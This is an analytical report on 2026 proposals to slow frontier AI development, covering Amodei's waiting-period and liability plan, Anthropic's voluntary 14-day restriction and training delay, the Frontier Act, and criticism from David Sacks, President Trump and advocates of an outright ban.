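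WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei's standard for blocking, unacceptable risk, would let officials act earlier. By the time a catastrophe is imminent, the system may already be very profitable, which would make a suspension much harder to order.

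The waiting period restricts what a model may do inside its own company, while customers could still buy it. This addresses a weakness in earlier refusals to release a model, which companies could bear partly because their staff kept using the withheld model to build the next one. The waiting period also spreads the loss among competitors. A laboratory that is two months ahead and waits 90 days alone falls a month behind, but it keeps its lead if its rival must wait just as long at the same stage.

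Anthropic is testing a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make the next generation more capable, though security and safety research can continue. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days alone and 60 to 90 days under a law gives a rough idea of how much more a company will give up when its rivals must do the same.

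Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. Companies would then bear more of the loss from a bad release, which the waiting and testing rules do not directly require.

### Capture, or too little

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain rules that suit it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that it would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes a similar point about certification. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts it would require,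 while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

Sacks is right about fixed costs, and a company that had just sold shares to the public had an obvious interest in rules that kept competitors out. But his charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Amodei limits the plan to companies at or near the frontier, which should spare most small custom models if Congress defines the frontier carefully. The waiting period applies after a large advance in capability, so it would restrict the leader most and give others time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to propose that. Exempting small developers has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

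When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that he was partly right, but one company's decision to slow down does not slow its rivals.

President Trump dismissed the September calls for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same rules would entrench the large companies.

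Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts expect it to leave the most dangerous advances possible. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would settle the commitment problem more firmly than an agency with discretion, but it would give up any benefits such systems could safely provide. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of these proposals, although Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

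An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while tightening controls on chip exports. One of his reasons not to pause is the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, neither of which depends on rivals. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, he would be unwilling to give up what AI could provide even under an agreement that removed all competition.
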